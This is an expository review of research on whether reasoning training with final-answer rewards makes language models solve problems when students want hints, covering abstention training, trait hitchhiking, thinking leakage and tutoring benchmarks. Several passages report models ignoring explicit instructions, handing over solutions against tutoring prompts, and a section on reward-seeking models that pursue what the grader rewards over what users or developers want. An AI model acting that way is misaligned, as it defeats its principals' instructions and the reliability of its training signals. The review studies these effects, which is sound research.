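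With about 30% of the training problems altered in this way, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on missing-premise problems, compared with 8.7 after answer-only training. Its GSM8K accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.9%. A version with a reward only for saying "I don't know" scored 48.7, so the more elaborate reward added only 3 points, and the scoring scale ranks responses in the same order as that reward does. Abstaining appeared early in training, while questions and formulas came more slowly.

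In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) rewarded a model with 3 billion weights for abstaining and for correctly naming what information was missing. The model remained as accurate on answerable questions. It received its reward immediately, without anyone replying. In *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), the model does get a reply. It earns more the earlier it stops to ask, then receives the missing information and earns a further reward for solving the problem. A penalty stops it from asking every time. In *SpeakRL* (2025), a model's questions were initially around 10 tokens long and often too vague to help, but they became longer and more specific during training.

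### When the tutor knows the answer

"I don't know" is a correct response to the race problem because the problem lacks information needed to solve it. But a tutor who tells a student to look again at the bracket in 3(x − 2) = 15 knows that x is 7 and withholds the answer so that the student can find it.

The remedies above depend on this difference. In Song and colleagues' mixture, 90% of the problems were solvable, and abstaining on a solvable problem earned 0. The student's equation is solvable, so the improved training would push a model to solve it just as the standard training does. The penalty Kalai and colleagues propose doesn't help either, because a model that is almost certain of its answer scores best by giving it, whatever the threshold. Tong and colleagues reward a question only when the problem is missing information.

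The reason abstaining declined also applies to hints. Abstaining earned nothing in training and became rarer, and a hint that stops short of the answer also earns nothing. The experiments are fair support for the second claim, that alternatives to answering fade, at least when somebody has posed a problem to solve. They are not evidence for the fourth claim, that tutoring suffers, because none of them involved a student.

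Asking for missing information is most like tutoring when the question is about the student's own work. The tutor doesn't know the answer to "How did you get from the first line to 3x − 2 = 15?", just as the model doesn't know the length of the race, so a model that has learned to ask for missing information might ask such questions more readily. But the training in *Pause or Fabricate?* then rewards the model for using the reply to solve the problem, whereas a tutor who gets a useful reply should usually leave the solving to the student.

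## Whether the solving habit spreads to requests for something other than a solution

Suppose the student with the equation writes, "Please don't solve this, just tell me whether my second line is right." Reasoning training gives a model a lot of practice at solving problems and very little at doing anything else with them. According to the third claim, this practice carries over, and the model works through the whole equation despite the student's request.

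### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether models follow a prompt when it conflicts with a problem they know well. They changed a condition in familiar problems so that the usual method gives the wrong answer. One puzzle resembles the classic one about breeding rabbits, whose numbers follow the Fibonacci sequence, but its rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and gave the usual sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which involves moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

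The test has 164 items, of which 34 come from AIME competitions, 50 from the hardest level of the maths problem set MATH500, and 80 from ten classic puzzles. For the maths items, a language model proposed 1,100 altered problems. A second model and then a person removed all but 84, because the rest were contradictory, had no solution or kept their old answer.

A model could answer wrongly because it missed the altered condition. Jang and colleagues therefore had another model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judge whether the first model had noticed the change. Their main score is the percentage of correct answers among the attempts that passed this check. The table gives this score for five of their comparisons.

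| Models compared | What changes | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | the model | 59.1 → 49.2 | 56.0 → 47.6 | 40.9 → 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | the model | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | private reasoning, off → on | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | private reasoning, off → on | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 69.4 |
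| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | private reasoning, off → on | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 | 80.0 → 65.9 |

The margins of error are wide, at about 5 to 8 points either side for the maths items and 3 to 5 for the puzzles. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same company as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores 8 to 10 points lower than that model on both maths sets, but the ranges overlap each time. The two score level on the puzzles, although QwQ-32B got more of them right overall (38% against 30%) because it registered the altered condition in 98% of its attempts, compared with only 73% for the older model. DeepSeek's pair shows a clearer gap, at least on the puzzles.

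The largest gap in the table, for Qwen3-235B, is weaker evidence about training than it looks, because it compares the same trained weights with private reasoning switched off and on. It therefore measures the effect of reasoning at length. The Gemini and Claude comparisons also measure this effect, and their gaps on the maths items are mostly small. Jang and colleagues say that they did not establish which part of reinforcement learning causes the problem.

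Their other measurements also suggest that the length of the reasoning matters. They compared each paragraph of an attempt with the solutions to the original and altered problems, and counted how many paragraphs were closer to the original solution. Scores held up until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In the reasoning models, the share grew as the reasoning went on. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.3 to 53.7. But its score on the original AIME problems fell from 75.4 to 31.1, a serious drawback for a tutor that needs to know the right answer.

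Telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it had to follow the instructions as written helped a little. Three versions of this message raised the score on the altered AIME items from 33.3 to between 38 and 45 and made no clear difference on the originals.

These tests differ from tutoring. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and box a final answer, so a model that solved the wrong problem was still giving the kind of response requested, not declining to coach. The original problems had also been public for some time, and some of the pull towards their usual solutions may come from pretraining text that contained them. The Tower of Hanoi case is the closest to a student's "please don't solve this", since the model read a plain instruction and reasoned its way around it, but it is only one example.

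### Habits that the reward never scores

Final-answer training can strengthen a behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how much. Take any property of a reply that a researcher can score, and call the score s. For the solving habit, s could be 1 for a reply that works the whole problem and 0 for any other reply. Let ω be the probability of a reply after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

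change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the replies that gain probability tend to be the ones with a high s. Biologists know this as the Price equation and use it to work out how far natural selection shifts a population's average for some trait, such as tail length, in each generation. A trait can spread because it tends to occur in animals that do well for other reasons, and Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in language models trait hitchhiking.

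The eight rollouts described earlier illustrate this. Five are correct solutions, two are wrong solutions and one is a question to the student, so the average of s is 0.875. Suppose an update makes each correct solution 10% more likely and takes that probability evenly from the other three rollouts, giving each of them an ω of about 0.83. The average of s rises to about 0.896, even though each wrong solution lost as much probability as the question did. Full solutions became more common because the reward checked only for the right number, and every reply with the right number was a full solution.

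If all eight replies had been full solutions, the covariance would have been zero and the habit could not have grown on that problem.

To test the formula on a real model, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has only half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D," and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and trained for 100 updates of 16 questions each. They then gave the model 512 new questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how much its answers changed with the suggestion.

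After training with suggestions that were right at least half the time, models followed almost every wrong suggestion. The reward had never scored agreement, but copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, and guessing is a reasonable strategy for a model this small. The formula's estimates closely tracked the measured change.

That is decent evidence that a correctness reward can strengthen a habit it doesn't score. Copying a suggested answer is a bad habit in a tutor, who has to tell a student when x = 17/3 is wrong. The result may not hold for large models that can do the sums, because they gain much less from copying. Soubki and colleagues also trained and tested only on arithmetic questions with suggestions. Applying the formula to a student asking for a hint would require measuring ω on requests for hints, and its value depends on how much an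 update on one kind of prompt changes the model's replies to another.

### Training one mode of a two-mode model

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 examine a case where the same model weights produce different behaviour under different prompts. Many recent models are hybrids with two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes private reasoning between two markers and then replies. In non-thinking mode, the software that prepares the prompt inserts both markers with nothing between them, and the model replies straight away. The modes are otherwise identical.

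In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three sizes of the hybrid model Qwen3 on maths problems, always in non-thinking mode. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 17% to 43% on 90 AIME problems in the same mode. Its replies also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and self-checking words like "wait" and "hmm" rose from 1.3 per reply to 13. The researchers then measured whether the original model gave each reply a higher probability under its thinking prompt or its non-thinking prompt. By this measure, the trained model's reply looked more like thinking than the original model's non-thinking reply in 94% of comparisons.

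So the model had begun to reason in its visible reply, which the empty markers were meant to prevent. Zhu and colleagues give several reasons to believe that this, more than any new skill, explains the higher scores. When they tripled the change that training had made to the weights, 51% of replies contained the marker that closes private reasoning, although no private reasoning was open. The original model had not written that marker once in 1,260 non-thinking replies. The exaggerated versions scored up to 72%, below the 74% that the original model reached in thinking mode. They also found a small part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes, and resetting it to its original values removed 75% of the improvement.

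Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached much the same conclusion with a different method and a second family of models. They averaged each untrained model's internal activity in thinking mode and in non-thinking mode, and used the difference between the averages as a direction from not thinking to thinking. Pushing an untrained model in this direction reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain in accuracy. They also pushed nine trained versions in the opposite direction, by as much as training had moved the model. Combining both tests, they attribute 42% to 79% of each version's gain to this shift. Pushing the trained models in a random direction did almost nothing.

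Zhu and colleagues trace the shift to the reward. Among replies to the same question, those with a higher advantage were more like thinking, presumably because replies that include checks are right more often. But reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. Liu and Honavar also trained models to imitate worked solutions, and the Qwen models moved more than twice as far towards thinking as they did under GRPO at the same accuracy.

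The empty markers act much like an instruction to answer without deliberating, and training weakened their effect because ignoring them earned more reward. A prompt that says "give only a hint" could lose its effect in the same way if a developer trained the model under that prompt and rewarded only final answers. This seems a fair reading of these experiments, and it is a reason not to expect a tutoring prompt to keep working when it is simply added to ordinary reasoning training.

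These studies don't show that a habit spreads to prompts that took no part in training. Every update used the non-thinking prompt, and non-thinking mode changed most. Liu and Honavar measured Qwen3-8B's internal state at two points in its GRPO training. In non-thinking mode, it had moved by 53% and then 66% of the original distance between the modes, compared with 6% and then 10% in thinking mode. Some of the stability of thinking mode is unsurprising, because training was already pushing the model toward its thinking-mode state. Still, this is the closest these studies come to testing an untrained prompt, and the model's state changed little there. Both teams also measured accuracy only on competition maths.

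### Why varied training might spread the habit further

Ordinary reasoning training covers maths, code, science and more, and that variety may affect whether the solving habit spreads. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across all the tasks.

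If a developer spreads the same amount of training evenly over twenty kinds of task instead of one, a strategy that works in all twenty gets as much practice as before, while a trick that works in only one gets a twentieth as much.

These researchers worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and aims for that. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and separate toy model, leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

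"Find the problem and solve it" also works across maths, code and science, so by this argument varied reasoning training should favour it over habits that suit only one subject. But "do what the request asks" works in all of those tasks too, and the two strategies earn identical rewards unless some requests ask for something other than a solution. Developers do include such requests, including the constraint-following prompts in *Tulu 3* and the ordinary conversation in DeepSeek-R1's last round of training. On this view, the number of subjects in the training matters less for tutoring than whether any of its tasks contain a problem that the model should leave unsolved.

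The direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed, and it concerns a different trait from the solving habit. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described an attempt to repeat this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect didn't appear. One replication by a student on a course doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model and its training.

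### Evidence that training stays narrow

Training often changes models less than developers hoped. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, says that alignment training (training meant to give a model good values and conduct) "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training that aims to change a model's general character often fails to, training on maths won't necessarily produce a general solving habit.

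How far the effects of training spread seems to depend on what the training contains. In experiments on older Claude models, Anthropic found that training directly on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. The effects of training on some very different material did carry over. This material included documents about the principles Claude should follow, stories about AI systems that behave well, and conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma. Anthropic's impression was that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing examples of it. A final-answer reward gives a model no reasons, so its effects may spread less, though findings about good conduct may not apply to a habit as simple as solving.

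Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* that models are still poor at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. As a result, they say, developers keep adding training environments, and each new field needs its own data. This is an argument in a blog post more than a finding, and carrying a habit over to a new request is probably easier than combining two skills. If they are right about what developers do, reasoning training will keep getting more varied, which, by Apollo Research's argument, favours whichever strategy works everywhere.

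Current models also follow many explicit instructions, and developers train them to do so. In Jang and colleagues' test, the extra messages recovered some of the lost accuracy. The model described in the previous section, which was trained only on answerable questions, still abstained when the prompt invited it to. The solving habit has more influence when a student doesn't say how to help than when the student asks only for a hint. The habit could therefore become a stronger default without becoming much harder to override with an instruction.

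### Keeping the problem and changing the request

Testing the third claim requires keeping the problem the same and changing only the request. The tester could ask a model to solve 3(x − 2) = 15, translate a word problem based on it into Spanish, name the equation's topic, rewrite the equation with smaller numbers, or check one line of a student's work, and then count the replies that contain an unrequested solution.

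Requests to translate a problem or sort problems by topic would be the most revealing, because neither task requires the answer. Requests to check a line are harder to judge, since a tutor may reasonably need to work part of the problem to see whether the line is right. For the same reason, the count of unrequested solutions should cover only the reply that the student sees. It is fine for a model to solve the equation in its private reasoning and then write "look at the bracket again."

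The kinds of requests that get unwanted solutions would matter as much as the total number. If the model solved problems it was only asked to translate, that would mean it tends to solve any problem it sees, almost regardless of the request. If it gave unwanted solutions only when the student asked for a hint or a check, the habit would be limited to the requests most like the training problems, but that would still be bad for tutoring. Either result would need a comparison with the same model before its reasoning training, and Olmo 3 is a convenient model for that.

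## How current models tutor, and how much of that predates reasoning training

Current models tutor badly in some measurable ways, at least when the prompt gives them little guidance. It is much less clear whether reasoning training contributes, because models without it have the same faults.

### Moments from real tutoring sessions

The most detailed test is TutorMoments, which Zhang and colleagues described in a working paper in July 2026. It uses transcripts of 462 online sessions, nearly all in maths, between human tutors and American students in grades 2 to 7. The tutors were trained volunteers or college students, and sessions averaged a little under an hour. Twenty-seven experienced maths teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked where the tutor tried, or should have tried, to scaffold or push for rigor.

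For each moment, the teachers wrote down what the situation called for, what the tutor did and how well it worked. In one case, a student starting a new problem said they could probably do it without help, but the tutor still led them through every step with guiding questions. The teacher called this over-scaffolding and said it stopped the tutor from seeing what the student understood.

An average of about 3.5 teachers described each moment. The researchers classified each moment by the majority view and excluded ties, leaving 738 moments that called for scaffolding and 260 that called for a push for rigor. The test uses all 260 rigor moments and a random 260 of the scaffolding moments, 520 in total.

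The experienced teachers often disagreed. When more than one of them commented on whether a moment suited scaffolding, they all agreed 68% of the time, and for rigor the figure was 63%. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since teachers may have had different parts of the same passage in mind. Still, they disagreed too often for a perfect score to be a realistic target. The disagreement matters less when comparing two prompts on the same moments.

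### How the replays work

At each moment, the researchers stopped the transcript and had a language model take over as the tutor. In one session Ai2 describes, the tutor asked what 4/4 means and the student just repeated "four fourths". The human tutor then stated the rule that a number over itself equals 1. In the replay, the model asked the student to think of a pizza cut into four pieces and say what they have if they have all four.

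The model writes three replies, and a simulated student answers after the first two. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student, using the full original transcript, including the part after the stopping point, and a description of how the original student behaved. Even with this information, the simulated students learned unnaturally well in pilot runs, so the researchers scored only what the tutor did.

Another Claude model does the scoring. It describes the tutor's actions, breaks the description into separate statements, and decides whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigor or over-scaffolded. This produces three scores:

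- appropriate scaffolding, the share of the 260 scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolded without over-scaffolding
- appropriate rigor, the share of the 260 rigor moments in which the tutor pushed for rigor without over-scaffolding
- avoiding over-scaffolding, the share of all 520 moments in which the tutor did not over-scaffold

A tutor who explains an answer and then asks the student to justify it may get no credit for rigor. A low rigor score can mean that the tutor pushed students too little, helped them too much, or both.

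The researchers checked this scoring against the teachers' notes on the human tutors. It detected scaffolding reliably and caught about 68% of the moments where at least one teacher saw over-scaffolding. It found only 55% of the pushes for rigor that teachers had noted, so the rigor scores are rougher than the others and may be too low.

### Two prompts and seven models

Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. The plain prompt tells the model it is tutoring a school student online and should "use everything you know about what makes great tutoring". The other, which they call evaluation-aware, explains the choice between scaffolding and rigor. It says the goal is to build understanding, not to get the student to a correct answer. It also describes over-scaffolding as the most common failure in tutoring and warns against accepting a quick correct answer without asking for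 more.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage under the plain prompt, then the percentage under the evaluation-aware prompt. The last row gives the human tutors' results in the same moments.

| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigor | Avoids over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5 → 85.8 | 20.8 → 83.1 | 46.2 → 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 → 83.1 | 8.5 → 79.2 | 43.7 → 91.3 |
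| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 → 89.6 | 22.3 → 71.2 | 54.6 → 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3 → 88.5 | 15.8 → 64.6 | 59.8 → 81.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9 → 77.3 | 4.6 → 53.1 | 17.3 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5 → 71.2 | 8.8 → 49.2 | 37.9 → 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1 → 73.8 | 2.3 → 40.4 | 18.8 → 59.8 |
| Human tutors | 45.8 | 18.2 | 49.6 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 earned the rigor point in only 12 of the 260 moments that called for it, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned it in 54. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 also over-scaffolded in about 83% of all moments. With the evaluation-aware prompt, GPT-5.5 earned the rigor point in 138 of the 260 moments and Claude Opus 4.8 in 216.

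Macina and colleagues give an example of the default behaviour from their own run of the test. A student had to decide which of two number sequences was arithmetic. Qwen3.8-27B, with the plain prompt, confirmed the student's answer, explained why it was right, and told the student to click "Check". The student replied, "Okay." Everything the model said was correct, but a tutor pushing for rigor would have asked the student to give the explanation.

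That run used 100 moments for each prompt, with a different simulated student and judge, both Gemini models. Scores under the plain prompt were much higher than in the original test. Claude Opus 4.8 got 48% for rigor, up from 21%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 31%, up from 16%. Scores therefore depend a good deal on the judge and the simulated student. The evaluation-aware prompt still raised rigor scores, to 92% for Opus and 83% for Flash. Opus also still ranked high on rigor with a judge from another company, which makes it less likely that the original judge was favouring a fellow Claude model.

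Ai2 has since added newer models to the *TutorMoments-Preview* leaderboard and reports that some of them combine good scores with quick replies. The leaderboard ranks models by the average of their scaffolding and rigor scores under the evaluation-aware prompt. A high rank therefore shows that a model tutors well when the prompt explains how, but the model may tutor differently without such a prompt.

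### What the prompt effect shows

Each model has the same weights under both prompts, so a model that pushes for rigor in 53% of moments after reading a page of instructions must already have been able to do so. Its 4.6% rate under the plain prompt mostly reflects a default rather than a missing skill. This makes one version of the fourth claim unlikely, that reasoning training removed the ability to hold back, because a prompt could not have restored so much of a lost ability.

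However, the evaluation-aware prompt nearly describes the scoring rules, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what the test rewards. The models' scores also rose more than their range of teaching did. With the longer prompt, most models asked students to justify their answers about three to five times as often as human tutors did, and this was most of how they adjusted to rigor moments. Human tutors were much more likely to let the student work alone.

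Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between scaffolding moments and rigor moments. A tutor who uses the same mix in both scores 0, and the human tutors scored about 0.18. GPT-5.5 scored 0.05 with the plain prompt and about 0.12 with the longer one. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 0.18, even though its rigor score quadrupled. It seems to have improved by using better moves in both kinds of moment, without becoming much more sensitive to which kind it was in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more sensitive, going from about 0.14 to above 0.3. These figures are rough because they come from only about 100 moments per model and prompt.

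The default still matters because most students will not write a page of tutoring instructions. Zhang and colleagues note that everyday users may type something even shorter than the plain prompt, such as "Can you tutor me?" The researchers do not know whether the companies' chat products then add their own tutoring instructions.

The prompt effect does not show where the default came from, since pretraining, preference training and reasoning training could each produce a default that a prompt can override. The test also can't separate these causes, because it ran all seven models with private reasoning switched on and included no non-reasoning model for comparison.

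### Comparison with human tutors

The human tutors scored about the same as the models did with the plain prompt, and their 18.2% for rigor was below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 but above the other models. The teachers had looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the test overrepresents missed opportunities and is weak evidence that models tutor as well as people. By Macina and colleagues' count, the human tutors used about 29% of their moves to tell the student answers or solve the problem alongside them, so the comparison also doesn't show that only models over-help.

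*A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compares the difficulty of the small tasks that human tutors and a language model set during a dialogue. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that puts a student's ability and a task's difficulty on the same scale. The paper matched 2,994 tasks set by human tutors with tasks set by the model. Of the 21 human tutors who had at least 20 matches, all but one set easier tasks than the model on average, which seems to contradict the usual complaint about models.

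Both findings can be true, because a tutor can set a hard task and then explain most of it, which TutorMoments would count as over-scaffolding. Hard tasks are also not always good ones, since a stuck student may need an easier step. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models generally ask less of students than human tutors do. *A Unified Response Framework* also criticises TutorMoments for relying only on language models as judges. Its own method relates a task's difficulty to a particular student's ability, which TutorMoments does not do, but neither test yet shows how much a real student learned.

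### How often models hand over the solution

Handover is closer to a yes-or-no question than over-scaffolding, which is a matter of degree. Two papers from a group at ETH Zurich count how often handover happens in existing models, as a starting point for training the group's own tutors.

In the more recent paper, Macina and colleagues had each model tutor a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 494 maths problems. The prompt told the tutor never to state the final answer before the student had reached it, and not to name the method until the student had tried something. These handover rates therefore measure how often each model gave the solution away despite instructions not to, so they are not defaults in the TutorMoments sense.

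The paper also defines handover broadly. On 3(x − 2) = 15, a tutor who opens with "Start by multiplying out the bracket" would fail, even though the reply never gives the answer, 7. The tutor would also fail if they phrased the same hint as a question.

| Tutor | Writes private reasoning | Dialogues with handover | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 93% | 91–95% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 98% | 96–99% |
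| Qwen3.8-27B | yes | 9% | 7–12% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | yes | 7% | 5–9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 5% | 4–8% |

The reasoning models are at both ends of this table. Qwen3-14B gave the solution away in nearly every dialogue, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever did. So a model with reasoning training can still follow an instruction to hold back. The table shows little else about the effect of that training, because the models differ in size, age and developer, and the only one without private reasoning is small and old. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the tests, including its own dialogues, but two other models scored nearly as low.

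Some of the other figures in that paper are misleading. Qwen3.5-4B handed over in only 17% of its dialogues, but 70% of its messages reached the student empty because its private reasoning had used up the space allowed, and an empty message can't give anything away. With Qwen3-14B, 26% of dialogues hit the length limit before they ended. That would tend to hide handovers, so it does not explain the 98%.

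Qwen3-14B also did well when tested on single replies. Macina and colleagues had it write the next message partway through existing tutoring conversations, and a scoring model trained to recognise good teaching rated its message above the human teacher's 70% of the time. Over a full dialogue, however, Qwen3-14B almost always gave the solution away, so tests of a single reply can evidently miss the problem.

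In the earlier paper, *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave away the solution in 29% of dialogues, compared with 93% in the later paper. Both papers used the same simulated student and problems from the same collection, but the earlier one had another model, Gemma 3 27B, judge whether the tutor had given away the solution. In half of its dialogues the student opened with an attempted solution, and in the other half the tutor spoke first, whereas in the later paper the student always opened with its first thoughts or questions. The papers also defined giving away the solution differently. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

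For that reason, GPT-4o's 35% in the 2025 paper and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 5% in the later one don't show that reasoning models hand over less. Comparisons within the 2025 paper are safer. None of its general-purpose models wrote private reasoning before replying, and they handed over in 29% to 61% of dialogues, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the highest and DeepSeek-V3 at 47%. Handover was common in these models, as it was with GPT-4 in the Turkish trial.

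### Where the default could come from

Macina and colleagues trace models' default of giving students the answer to pretraining text and preference training, which both precede reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the later stages of training, which reward helpfulness, and Ai2 gives a similar explanation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, attributes giving answers unprompted to "ordinary helpfulness or task-success pressure". Task-success pressure could come from final-answer rewards as well as from raters who like complete replies.

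None of these works tested its explanation, but the explanations lead to different predictions. If pretraining text is the main cause, a base model asked to continue a few lines of a tutoring transcript should already tend to state solutions. Pretraining text also contains lesson transcripts and advice for teachers, which may be where models learned the tutoring moves they make when given the longer prompt. So pretraining could explain both why models state solutions by default and why they can do otherwise.

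If preference training is the main cause, handover should jump at that stage. The jump should be smaller if the raters see whole dialogues instead of single replies, or if the developer tells them to value questions.

If final-answer rewards cause handover, it should rise during reasoning training, probably more in maths and coding than in other subjects, since most of the training problems are in those two. A preference for helpful-looking replies should affect history homework just as much. TutorMoments can't distinguish these explanations because nearly all its sessions are in maths.

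Programming would be a good place to look for this difference, because requests for help with a bug closely resemble some of DeepSeek's training problems, and handover there usually means returning the corrected code. But there is less evidence about programming, since TutorMoments and the two Zurich papers cover only maths. The nearest evidence from a computing subject is *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), which studied students in an introductory AI course who used a language model without any tutoring instructions. Replies that gave little assistance were rare. The students were real, which is an advantage over the replays, but the data come from one course and one model, and there were so few low-assistance replies that it was hard to check the automatic classifier on them. The study can't show whether the model would have given more hints before reasoning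 training.

Reasoning models differ in how they tutor, which suggests that the final-answer reward is not the whole explanation. With the same plain prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided over-scaffolding in 60% of moments and GPT-5.5 in 17%. All seven models in TutorMoments write private reasoning, so they must differ either in the amount and kind of reasoning training or in some other part of their training. Companies don't publish enough about their training to tell which.

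Comparisons between companies' models also fail to isolate the effect of reasoning training when the result favours reasoning models. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's LearnLM team, which works on AI for education, had 189 educators act out learning situations with two models in turn, without knowing which was which. Another 206 experts then judged which model had supported the learner better. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, ahead of OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. This shows that educators can prefer a reasoning model. But Google was testing its own model against its competitors' and had been working on Gemini's teaching for some time, so the ranking doesn't show how reasoning training affected any of the models.

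### One model at several stages of training

To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same tutoring prompts to one model at each stage of its training. A single search found no published studies of this kind, but it could have missed one.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* has the closest design. It followed one small open model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 successive versions saved during reasoning training, measuring the model's answers and internal activity at each one. The researchers used only grade-school arithmetic and limit their conclusions to that model and task. The same method would work with tutoring prompts instead of arithmetic problems.

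On TutorBench, Scale AI's test of tutoring skills, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.2 with private reasoning and 49.8 without it, each with a margin of error of about a point. This suggests that thinking before replying makes little difference to this model's tutoring. It doesn't show the effect of reasoning training, because both scores come from the same trained weights.

TutorBench also measures tutoring skills other than holding back. The models averaged 53.4% on identifying correct and incorrect steps in a student's work, and 37.4% on offering alternative solutions, examples and analogies. Scores have not risen steadily with newer models. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 55.3, 54.1 and 53.5. By spring 2026, Scale Labs ranked Meta's Muse Spark first by a wide margin at 68.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro second at 56.6, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, was still third. The scores show no clear rise or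 fall, but this is weak evidence about whether more reasoning training helps or harms tutoring, because too much else changes from one release to the next.

Researchers could test this directly with Olmo 3 by running the versions from before and after its reasoning training through TutorMoments with both the plain and the evaluation-aware prompts. If scores fell only under the plain prompt, the training would have strengthened the default without changing the model's ability to tutor. If they fell under both, the model would have become worse at tutoring even when told how to do it. If neither score moved, the default must have come from an earlier stage, at least for Olmo 3.

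The researchers would have to test both versions with the same judge, simulated student and definition of handover, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate moved so much when those changed. They would also have to count empty and unfinished replies separately, since the version with reasoning training is more likely to run out of space. Adding sessions in a subject such as history would show whether any change was confined to maths.

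## Whether skill at solving problems helps or hinders a tutor

A strong argument against the claim that reasoning training harms tutoring is that a tutor has to be able to solve the problem. A tutor who can't work out that x is 7 won't notice that a student's answer of 17/3 is wrong, and may give an unhelpful hint. If coaching depends on this ability, reasoning training provides part of what a tutor needs, and that benefit could outweigh a somewhat stronger habit of giving solutions.

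In the Turkish trial, the GPT Tutor prompt included teachers' solutions, which made up for GPT-4's weak maths. Most students who use a chatbot have no answer key to give it, so the model has to solve the problems itself.

### Solving a problem and finding a student's mistake

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) tested maths tutors built on GPT-4 and GPT-5 on solving problems and checking worked solutions step by step. The tutors were more likely to assess the steps accurately on problems they solved correctly, but they still made mistakes. Assessing was much harder than solving, especially when the worked solution contained an error, which is when a student most needs accurate feedback. The two skills could be linked even if neither supports the other, because a hard problem is hard both to solve and to mark.

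Giving the model the solution is a more direct test. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in incorrect solutions to school word problems. The models struggled even when they had a correct reference solution. A corrected version of the student's own working, written by Llama 3 70B, helped much more, particularly for the more capable models. The paper takes this as a sign that general solving ability has little bearing on finding errors.

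That conclusion may go too far, because writing a corrected version of the student's working takes solving skill. A reference solution to 3(x − 2) = 15 might begin by dividing both sides by 3, which does little to show where a student who multiplied out the bracket went wrong. A corrected version would have 3x − 6 = 15 where the student wrote 3x − 2 = 15. So a tutor probably does need to solve the problem, but using the student's method. A final-answer reward gives a model no practice in following that method, since any method that reaches 7 earns the same reward.

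### Models that solve well and scaffold badly

Solving and teaching came apart more sharply when Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, tested eight models on seven tasks. The tasks fall into three groups:

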